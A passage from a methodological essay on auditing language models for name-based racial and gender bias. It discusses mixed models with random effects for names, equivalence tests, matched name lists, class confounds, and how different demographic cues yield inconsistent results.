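Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles of each type from the same benchmark and attached 40 names from Elder and Hayes's database, five for each combination of four races and two genders. They tested whether the direction of bias depends on how the auditor asks the question. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking of four applications.

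They found no reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage, and none of their 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction for multiple tests. The closest thing to a racial gap was in the hiring ratings, where applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092).

Unlike most of the other audits, this one allows for differences between names. Its mixed model has random intercepts for the profile, the "name pair" and the *bundle*, the set of four applications that the language model ranks together. "Name pair" appears to mean a first name with its surname, since the audit has 40 pairs, five for each combination of race and gender. If so, the intercept serves the same purpose as `(1 | name)`, unlike an intercept for the man–woman pairs in Hoffstedde and colleagues' Japanese hiring audit.

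The estimated standard deviation between names was only 0.004 times that of the ratings, or about 0.005 points. Leaving out each name in turn changed no main contrast by more than 0.02 standard deviations. A change that large would halve the hiring gap, which is 0.04 standard deviations, but the small variance between names suggests that the actual changes in the ratings were well below that limit.

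The published intervals are Wald intervals, which do not allow for the small number of names. Pooling men and women leaves ten names per race, so a by-name t-test would have 18 degrees of freedom and use a multiplier of 2.10 instead of 1.96. Because the design is balanced, with every name on every profile, the mixed model's standard error should be close to the by-name one. The interval for hiring would then run from about −0.001 to 0.095, with a p-value of about 0.056. The authors' conclusion would not change, since they had already declined to call the gap significant.

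Comparisons within one gender are less certain. In a comparison of five Black women's names with five White women's names, the standard error would be about 1.4 times as large and the multiplier would be 2.31, so the interval would extend about 0.075 points in either direction instead of 0.045. Such a comparison could miss gaps larger than the one the audit found.

The lending results give some support for a small advantage. Black names scored higher there too, by 0.045 points (interval 0.016 to 0.074), although this difference also wasn't significant after correction for 36 tests. But both domains used the same 40 names, so if the ten Black names happened to be slightly more appealing than Black names in general, both gaps would be too large.

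When a bundle contained the same profile under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time, so these rankings gave no information about a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used bundles of four profiles of different quality, balanced so that each race appeared equally often at each quality and in each position. In these bundles, the first application listed gained 0.11 places on average because of its position.

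To test whether the wording of the question mattered, they reran part of the hiring audit with two rewordings. Under one of them, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White names, a gap almost seven times the size of the original and in the opposite direction. But the rerun had paired each profile with only some of the names, and the profiles with Black names happened to be weaker. In the main audit, those profiles averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the profiles that had White names in the rerun. After adjusting for this difference, the effect of the rewording on the gap was −0.01 points. The main audit avoided the problem by putting every name on every profile. A random intercept for names would not have corrected the imbalance, because it accounts for differences between names, not between profiles.

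### What a null result needs

Ignoring name variance makes confidence intervals too narrow. An analysis that finds no significant difference with these intervals would normally find none with wider ones either. But an *equivalence test*, which checks whether any difference is smaller than some limit, requires the whole interval to lie within that limit, so intervals that are too narrow make the test too easy to pass.

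Vohra and Ravikiran make both kinds of claim. They set their limits in advance at the size of the gaps in the charitable-aid study, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 places in a ranking. For hiring ratings, the data exclude an advantage of more than 0.084 points. Using 18 degrees of freedom raises this to about 0.087, which is still below the 0.090 limit, so the claim holds with names as the unit of analysis.

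The claim about rankings is less secure. The first 150 hiring bundles left too much uncertainty, so Vohra and Ravikiran added another 600. In a mixed model fitted to the new bundles, names accounted for most of the variation, and the interval was five times as wide as the one from the first 150. The model failed to converge when fitted to all 750 bundles together, so they replaced it with a regression clustered by bundle, which excludes a penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black names.

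They had good reason to distrust an interval that became wider with four times as much data. But clustering by bundle treats the names as fixed, although the same ten names per race recur throughout the 750 bundles. A standard deviation between names of about 0.05 places would push the bound past the limit of 0.067. The standard deviation they report for names elsewhere is roughly a tenth of that 0.05, so the conclusion is probably right, but this assumes that names matter as little in side-by-side rankings as in the mixed models that converged. They have released the responses, so a by-name analysis could check this.

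Young and Matthews also found no significant differences and claimed equivalence. In their first study, four models assessed six patients with acute pain. Their second study covered 24 configurations of 17 models and added 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain, a public data set. In half of its 1,386 comparisons, the prompt stated the patient's race, and in the other half only a name suggested it. No comparison remained significant after correction.

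The six acute cases used two names per group, such as Greg Baker and Todd Walsh for White men. Young and Matthews describe this as a way to separate one name's peculiarities from a group effect. But with only two names per group, a by-name comparison would need a t of 4.30 to be significant. They recommend that future audits use "several names per group", which is sounder than their own design for these cases.

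The Q-Pain part is better, with ten names per group, and its main conclusion still holds after a rough correction. Young and Matthews treated the 50 cases as independent. But the cases come in five sets of ten, and each group's ten names appear in the same order in every set, so each name appears in five cases. At worst, if five cases with the same name gave no more information than one, the intervals should be √5, or about 2.2, times as wide, and slightly wider still because there are only ten names.

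In 237 of the 238 comparisons of pain ratings on these cases, the published intervals exclude a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The worst-case correction would raise that bound to about 0.6 points, still well within the one-point limit that Young and Matthews used for their main equivalence tests. For opioid decisions, however, their first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

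### Agreement between different lists

The audits of recent models mostly find an advantage for Black names or a disadvantage for White men's names. The later models in Gao and colleagues' audit tend to favour Black applicants, and Black names have a small advantage in Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings. White men's names come last in the significant results of Morla and colleagues. The few differences that Young and Matthews found significant within a single model also favoured Black patients.

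These four results do not rest on independent samples of names, because three of the audits drew on the list from Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment. Morla and colleagues took all ten of their White first names and nine of their ten Black ones from it. Gao and colleagues also drew on it, and Young and Matthews followed it for most of the White and Black names in their acute-pain cases. An oddity in that list could therefore affect all three audits.

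Vohra and Ravikiran's audit is more useful as a check, because it changes the source of the names but keeps the profiles. This is close to the usual advice for replicating an experiment with new stimuli. The advantage for Black names kept its direction with the new names but was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The models and the rating scale also changed, so we can't tell how much of the earlier result was due to its 30 names.

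The older results, however, are hard to attribute to the choice of names. Salinas and colleagues found disadvantages for Black names in GPT-4 using a set of names that overlaps substantially with Bertrand and Mullainathan's. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants, but other models later favoured Black applicants on the same lists of names. If the gap came only from an unlucky choice of names that affected all models alike, it would not have changed direction.

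## When names may be treated as fixed, and what random effects cannot repair

Critics objected to Clark's advice to treat words as a sample within three years, and an auditor could raise the same objections about names. Some of these objections justify treating names as fixed when the claim is narrow enough, but none justifies a claim about a group based on only a handful of names.

### Words that nobody drew at random

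Wike and Church (1976) made two of these objections in the journal that had published Clark's paper. They argued that experimenters choose words to suit the experiment, so the random sampling that the test assumes never happened. They also argued that the test is stricter, so researchers who use it will miss more real effects. The journal printed several responses together as *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976). These included Cohen's "Random means random" and a response in which Clark defended his position that researchers who want to generalise beyond their words have to allow for differences between those words.

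The first objection is right that auditors seldom draw names at random. They usually pick them from published lists, often choosing the most distinctive. But a non-random choice adds a second problem to the one Clark identified. If an auditor uses the first ten names she thinks of, those names differ from one another, and they may also be unusual as a set. A random effect for names accounts for the differences between them but not for the possibility that the set is unusual, and a fixed effect accounts for neither.

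Psychologists rarely sample their participants at random either. They recruit students or online workers, yet still count differences between people as a source of error. Baayen and colleagues draw this parallel when they recommend modelling words, like participants, as random variables.

The objection does limit the population that the result describes. *Statistical models*, a guide to analysing linguistic data, distinguishes the sampled population, which the units in a study represent, from the target population, which the researcher wants to describe. If an auditor takes her names from a list of highly distinctive ones, her sampled population is highly distinctive names, not the names of all Black applicants.

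The objection about power is also correct, since a by-name test detects fewer real effects than a call-level test. But the call-level test also produces many false positives. In the earlier example with five names per group and 200 calls per name, it is significant in about 81% of audits when there is a true one-point gap and in 51% when there is none. A significant result is therefore only 1.6 times as likely with a gap as without one, which makes it weak evidence of a gap. The by-name test is significant in 26% of audits with a gap and 5% without, a ratio of about five.

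### Matched and counterbalanced lists

Many readers of Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) concluded that experiments that balance their words need no allowance for differences between words. An experimenter can *counterbalance* words by using each one in every condition, with different participants, or match the words in one condition to those in the other.

Chang and Lane (2016), in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, call this a misinterpretation. They quote Raaijmakers himself, who in 2003 called the claim "absolutely untrue". He wrote that counterbalancing solves the problem of badly matched materials, but "it does not eliminate the issue of generality".

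Chang and Lane show why with invented ratings of ice cream and cake. Three people rate ice cream in three flavours, and three other people rate cake in the same flavours. The ice cream ratings are the same in both versions of the data, but the cake ratings differ:

| Flavour | Ice cream | Cake, version A | Cake, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
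| **Average** | **6.7** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

A test that averages over flavours gives p = 0.001 in both versions, because each person's average is the same in both. In version A, ice cream is better in every flavour by a fairly similar margin, and a mixed model gives p = 0.019. In version B, the first flavour is better as cake and the third is far better as ice cream, so three other flavours might have given a different result, and the mixed model gives p = 0.18. Using the same flavours for both foods controls for how good each flavour is, but not for which food it suits.

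An auditor can counterbalance résumés by sending each one under names from both groups, and then has to allow for a gap that varies between résumés. She cannot counterbalance first names that belong to only one group, so she has to match them instead, for example on frequency, length or typical age. Matching helps to the extent that it makes the two names in a pair score alike. If it removes a share ρ of the name variance, then with N pairs and negligible call noise,

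variance of the gap = 2σ²_name × (1 − ρ)/N

Variation between names drops out of the comparison only if the pairs are perfectly matched (ρ = 1). Otherwise, the gap between the two names varies from pair to pair, which is why a mixed model of matched names includes a random slope for group.

Matching also reduces the degrees of freedom. Five pairs leave 4, compared with 8 for ten unmatched names, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.31 to 2.78. Matching therefore has to remove roughly 30% of the name variance before it narrows the interval. An auditor who matches on the number of letters, when the model responds to age and class, may end up with a wider interval than if she had ignored the pairs.

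Baayen disputes the common belief that comparing matched sets of items high and low on one property is the most powerful way to isolate it, citing Cohen on what researchers lose when they reduce a continuous measure to two categories. The strength of a name's racial association is also continuous. An auditor could use names from the whole range instead of two matched lists, with the share of bearers who are Black as one predictor and frequency, age and class as others. She would still need a random effect for names, because those predictors will not explain everything about a name.

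Researchers outside psycholinguistics were slow to make such allowances. In two 2015 issues of a journal of experimental psychology, Chang and Lane counted 34 articles that aimed to generalise across both people and stimuli, of which only 12 used an appropriate mixed model.

### Three claims from one audit

*Statistical models* treats fixed and random effects as answering two different, legitimate questions, and recommends reporting both answers in many cases. An audit can support at least three claims, and each needs a different standard error.

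For the claim "this model scores these names differently", names are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from the calls. In the accountant audit, each name's average comes from 100 calls and has a standard error of 1 point, so the difference between two names has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The ten names form 45 pairs. If the auditor divides the 5% threshold by 45 to correct for multiple comparisons, two names have to differ by about 4.6 points for the difference to be significant.

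Seventeen pairs do. Nine of them pair names from the same group, such as Emily and Anne, and eight pair names from different groups. The audit therefore provides firm evidence that the model reacts to individual names, but it includes too few names to establish a difference between groups.

This can matter a great deal to the people concerned. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70 on a single call, and scores under each name follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The same résumé would pass 76% of the time under Emily, whose average is 77, and 31% of the time under Latoya, whose average is 65. An applicant called Latoya would pass less than half as often as Emily, whether or not the model scores Keisha and Tamika just as low. An applicant called Anne, with an average of 69, would pass 46% of the time and could make the same kind of complaint. Both applicants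 could show that the model treated them worse than Emily without using a random effect.

The claim covers only the résumé, template and model that the auditor used. If she singles out the lowest-scoring name after seeing the results, she should also query the model again with that name, because the lowest average is probably low partly by chance.

**"This model treats the two groups on this list differently."** Names are fixed here too if the auditor tests the whole list. An employer who wants to know how a model treated last year's applicants, for example, has all their names. If she tests only part of a list, chosen at random, the name variance counts in proportion to the share she did not test. Here is how the standard error of the three-point gap in the accountant audit depends on the claim:

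| Names the claim covers | Share tested | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ten names in the audit | 100% | 0.63 | 4.7 |
| A list of 10 names per group | 50% | 1.53 | 2.0 |
| A list of 20 names per group | 25% | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| A practically unlimited population | Close to 0% | 2.07 | 1.4 |

The data are the same in every row. Because the name variance is estimated from ten names, the gap would have to be at least about 2.3 standard errors to be significant in the last three rows. It is smaller than that, so it is significant only for the ten names themselves. The employer would also need the last row to predict how the model will treat next year's applicants, who will have new names.

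Even for a complete list, a significant gap in the fixed analysis shows that the two sets of names have different averages, but not that race caused the difference. Almost any two sets of names have different averages. The ten names in the accountant audit can be split into two sets of five in 252 ways, and in 152 of them (60%) the sets differ by more than the 1.24 points needed for significance in the call-level analysis. An auditor who sorted the names by an irrelevant property, such as their last letter, would therefore have had a good chance of finding a "significant" effect of that property.

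The claim "This model disadvantages the group" extends to names the auditor did not test, so she has to treat names as random, using either a by-name test or a mixed model with a term for names. In the accountant audit, the result is not significant when names are treated as random. A report can make all three claims if each has its own interval.

### Traits that most names in a group share

A random effect for names accounts for chance in which names were sampled. But if most names in one group share a trait that most names in the other group lack, a larger sample will show the same difference between the groups.

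Suppose a model ignores race but takes 2 points off any name that suggests a lower social class. If 80% of the distinctively Black names and 30% of the White ones suggest it, the expected gap is 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1 point. With five names per group and no call noise, the standard error is about 0.54, so the auditor would probably find nothing. With 500 names per group, the standard error falls to about 0.05, and the gap is about 18 standard errors from zero. The auditor would be right that the model gives Black names lower scores on average. But if she attributed the gap to race itself, she would be wrong, and the larger sample would have made her more confident in that explanation.

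Simonsohn made this argument about human employers in a post on the blog Data Colada. He wrote that distinctively Black names such as Jamal and Lakisha signal low status while typical White names do not, so employers who turned Jamal down might have been reacting to race or to status. Using many names helps with the quirks of particular names, such as the age that "Jennifer" suggests, but not with a trait that most of a group's names share. Bertrand and Mullainathan used nine names for each combination of race and sex, which could not solve that problem.

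Simonsohn preferred to avoid names where possible. To signal gender, researchers can use pronouns alone, as one study of hiring in science did. Where names are necessary, he suggested choosing comparison names that would get the same treatment if the hypothesis were false. Jamal's counterpart might then be Bubba or Billy Bob instead of Greg. These names could bring in new associations, such as rural life, so he also described a more systematic method.

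He had used it to test whether people tend to marry partners with similar names, such as Eric and Erica. As comparisons for Eric, he looked for men whose wives' first names had the distribution most similar to that of Erics' wives, leaving out names that began with E. The closest matches were Joseph, Frank and Carl, who married Ericas about as often as Erics did. For Jamal, a researcher could look for non-Black names with a similar distribution of occupations, postcodes or criminal records.

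Mullainathan, whom Simonsohn consulted about a draft, doubted that studies of race should control for status, because the two are correlated in real life. They disagree partly about which question to ask. An employer who wants to know how a model's response to names will affect Black applicants needs to include the effect of the names' class associations, because the applicants' own names have them too. But for a researcher testing whether the model responds to race apart from class, those associations are a rival explanation.

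The surveys support Simonsohn's premise. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgements of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people in five studies. Respondents expected people with Black names to have less education and lower incomes than people with White names, and rated people with Hispanic names lower still. In three of the studies, which used ten first names for each of four groups, only seven of the 40 names differed significantly from their group's average in perceived education, and five in perceived income. A fourth study used more names, and ratings varied widely within each group, but most White names still ranked above most Black ones. In these data, class is therefore largely a trait that the names in a group share, and a random effect for names does not remove a confound of that kind.

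Stating a person's class in the profile helps only in part. In the fifth study, Crabtree and colleagues told respondents that the named person had a high school diploma, a state university degree or an Ivy League degree. People with Black names still seemed lower in class at every level of education, though the Ivy League degree narrowed the difference considerably. The surveys asked people directly about education, income or class, so they may overstate how much an employer thinks about class when reading a name. They also don't show what a language model associates with a name.

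Crabtree and colleagues describe the overlap between race and class as either a "feature" or a "bug", depending on the researcher's purpose. They warn that controlling for class can remove part of the effect under study. If a model infers that an applicant is poor because her name suggests she is Black, then comparing only names that seem equally poor hides some of the model's response to race.

An auditor can add a class rating to the mixed model, as in `score ~ group + class + (1 | name)`, so that the group effect compares names with the same rating. But if most White names rank above most Black ones, that comparison depends on the few names whose ratings overlap, or on assuming that scores change linearly with class. The Black names in the overlap, such as Jalen and Nia, are also likely to signal race weakly, a problem Gaddis found among names favoured by better-educated mothers.

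### Did legislators respond to class?

A name can signal class without anyone acting on that signal. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, tested this with an earlier audit of American state legislators. In 2010 the audit sent 6,951 emails asking for information under 123 names (46 White, 42 Latino and 35 Black). White legislators answered emails from White names more often than emails from the others.

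Butler and Homola looked up almost 9.3 million registered voters who shared a first name with one of the 123 senders. For each name, they calculated the voters' party affiliations and a "political resources" score that combined income, education, housing and turnout. If legislators were responding to those signals instead of race, they should also have favoured wealthier or politically friendlier names within each racial group.

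They found no sign of this. None of the 15 correlations within groups was significant, and their average size was about 0.1, compared with 0.33 for the correlation between race and response rates. The two closest to significance had the wrong sign for the class explanation. The racial gap remained intact after controlling for political resources and for the chance that the sender belonged to the legislator's party.

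This is good evidence against a strong class effect, but it has gaps. With 35 to 46 names per group, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant. Each name appeared on only about 57 emails, so if legislators answered around half of them, chance alone would give the response rates a standard deviation of six or seven percentage points. That much noise could hide a moderate correlation. The voter data also describe the people who have each name, not how legislators perceive them, and Crabtree and colleagues point out that Americans often misjudge economic reality. If legislators assumed that everyone with a distinctively Black name was poor, comparing names within that group could not detect an effect of perceived class, because perceived class would not vary.

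An auditor of a language model can run a stronger version of the same test by making more calls to reduce the noise in each name's average, using hundreds of names per group, and prompting the model for the class it associates with each name. If scores rise with perceived class within both groups, class probably contributes to the gap between them. If they don't, the auditor still cannot rule out an association that all the names in a group share equally.

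### Everything else that stayed the same

Names are one of many things that an auditor fixes and then generalises over. In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), Yarkoni argues that psychologists routinely make verbal claims far broader than their statistical models support. Stimuli are his clearest example, but studies also fix the task, the instructions, the setting and much else. Leaving one of these factors out of the model amounts to assuming that it makes no difference.

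In an audit, those factors include the template, the occupation, the rating scale and the model version. Suppose the racial gap varies across templates with a standard deviation of 1 point. An auditor who tests 500 names per group under a single template has almost eliminated the uncertainty from names. But a claim about templates in general still has a standard error of at least 1 point, and she cannot estimate that error from one template.

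Yarkoni recommends more modest claims and richer models with more random effects. In a reply titled *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability*, Bear and Phillips argue that the variation between stimuli is often systematic, because researchers choose stimuli with a hypothesis in mind. For example, when Strickland and Suben (2012) gave different hypotheses to the people who wrote the materials for a study, the results tended to favour whichever hypothesis the writers had been given.

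In a name audit, even a weak hunch about which names to pick can produce a false group difference. Suppose an auditor expects bias against Black applicants and has 80 candidate names per group. She picks the 20 White names she finds most appealing and the 20 Black names she finds least appealing. If her impressions correlate with the model's name effects at only 0.3, the two lists will differ by about three-quarters of a name standard deviation even with no group effect. With negligible call noise, a by-name test would be significant in about two-thirds of such audits. The test works as designed, but it assumes that her names are typical of their groups, which they are not.

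The auditor has to fix this problem before the analysis. They can write down a rule for which names are eligible and let a computer draw from them, or leave the choice to someone who doesn't know what the audit is testing.

### Other signals of the same group

Even a fair sample of names covers only one way of signalling a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four kinds of cue: first names, explicit labels such as "Black male", earlier conversations with users from the group, and, for race only, a translation into African American English. They sent three language models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice. The user's race and gender should not have changed the answers to these questions, one of which was whether to see a doctor about unexplained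 weight loss.

For each prompt, they measured how far a cue shifted the answer from the model's answer without any cue. They then correlated these shifts between different cues for the same racial group. Three lists of names with little overlap correlated at about 0.99. Names and explicit labels correlated at about 0.84. Earlier conversations correlated at about 0.7 with the other kinds of cue, and dialect at only about 0.49.

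The name lists could still disagree about a small gap between groups despite their correlation of 0.99. The shifts under Black names and under White names also correlated at about 0.99, so most of what the lists have in common is the effect of adding any name to the prompt. To find out whether the lists agree about bias, an auditor would have to compare the gaps themselves.

Names usually produced little or no average gap between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. Tonneau and colleagues found that in eight of nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. An audit with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

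The majority is not necessarily right, however. Race had seven cues, counting each name list and each set of conversations separately. If each cue pointed in a random direction, about 34% would be in the minority on average, so the figure for race is close to what an auditor might see if the cues had no consistent direction.

One reason for the disagreement is that names may not signal race to a model as clearly as auditors assume. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users with Black names as Black in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the list, and Llama 3.1 8B in 4.7% to 11.2%. Both identified more than 99% from explicit labels. If a model does not connect a name with a group, an audit that uses names can miss a difference in treatment that would appear if the group were stated. Explicit labels don't always reveal a bias that names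 miss, though. Young and Matthews found no significant differences with either labels or names in their pain audit.

A cue can also change the answer without signalling the group. The third model, OLMo2 7B, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet its gaps under dialect were the largest of any model. It may have been reacting to the grammar or formality of the request. The dialect comparison also had no White counterpart because it compared African American English with unmarked standard English.

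A random effect for names extends a result to other names, but not to labels, conversations or dialect. A random effect for the type of cue would help little, because there are only four types and nobody drew them from a larger population. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues instead of a single pooled figure.
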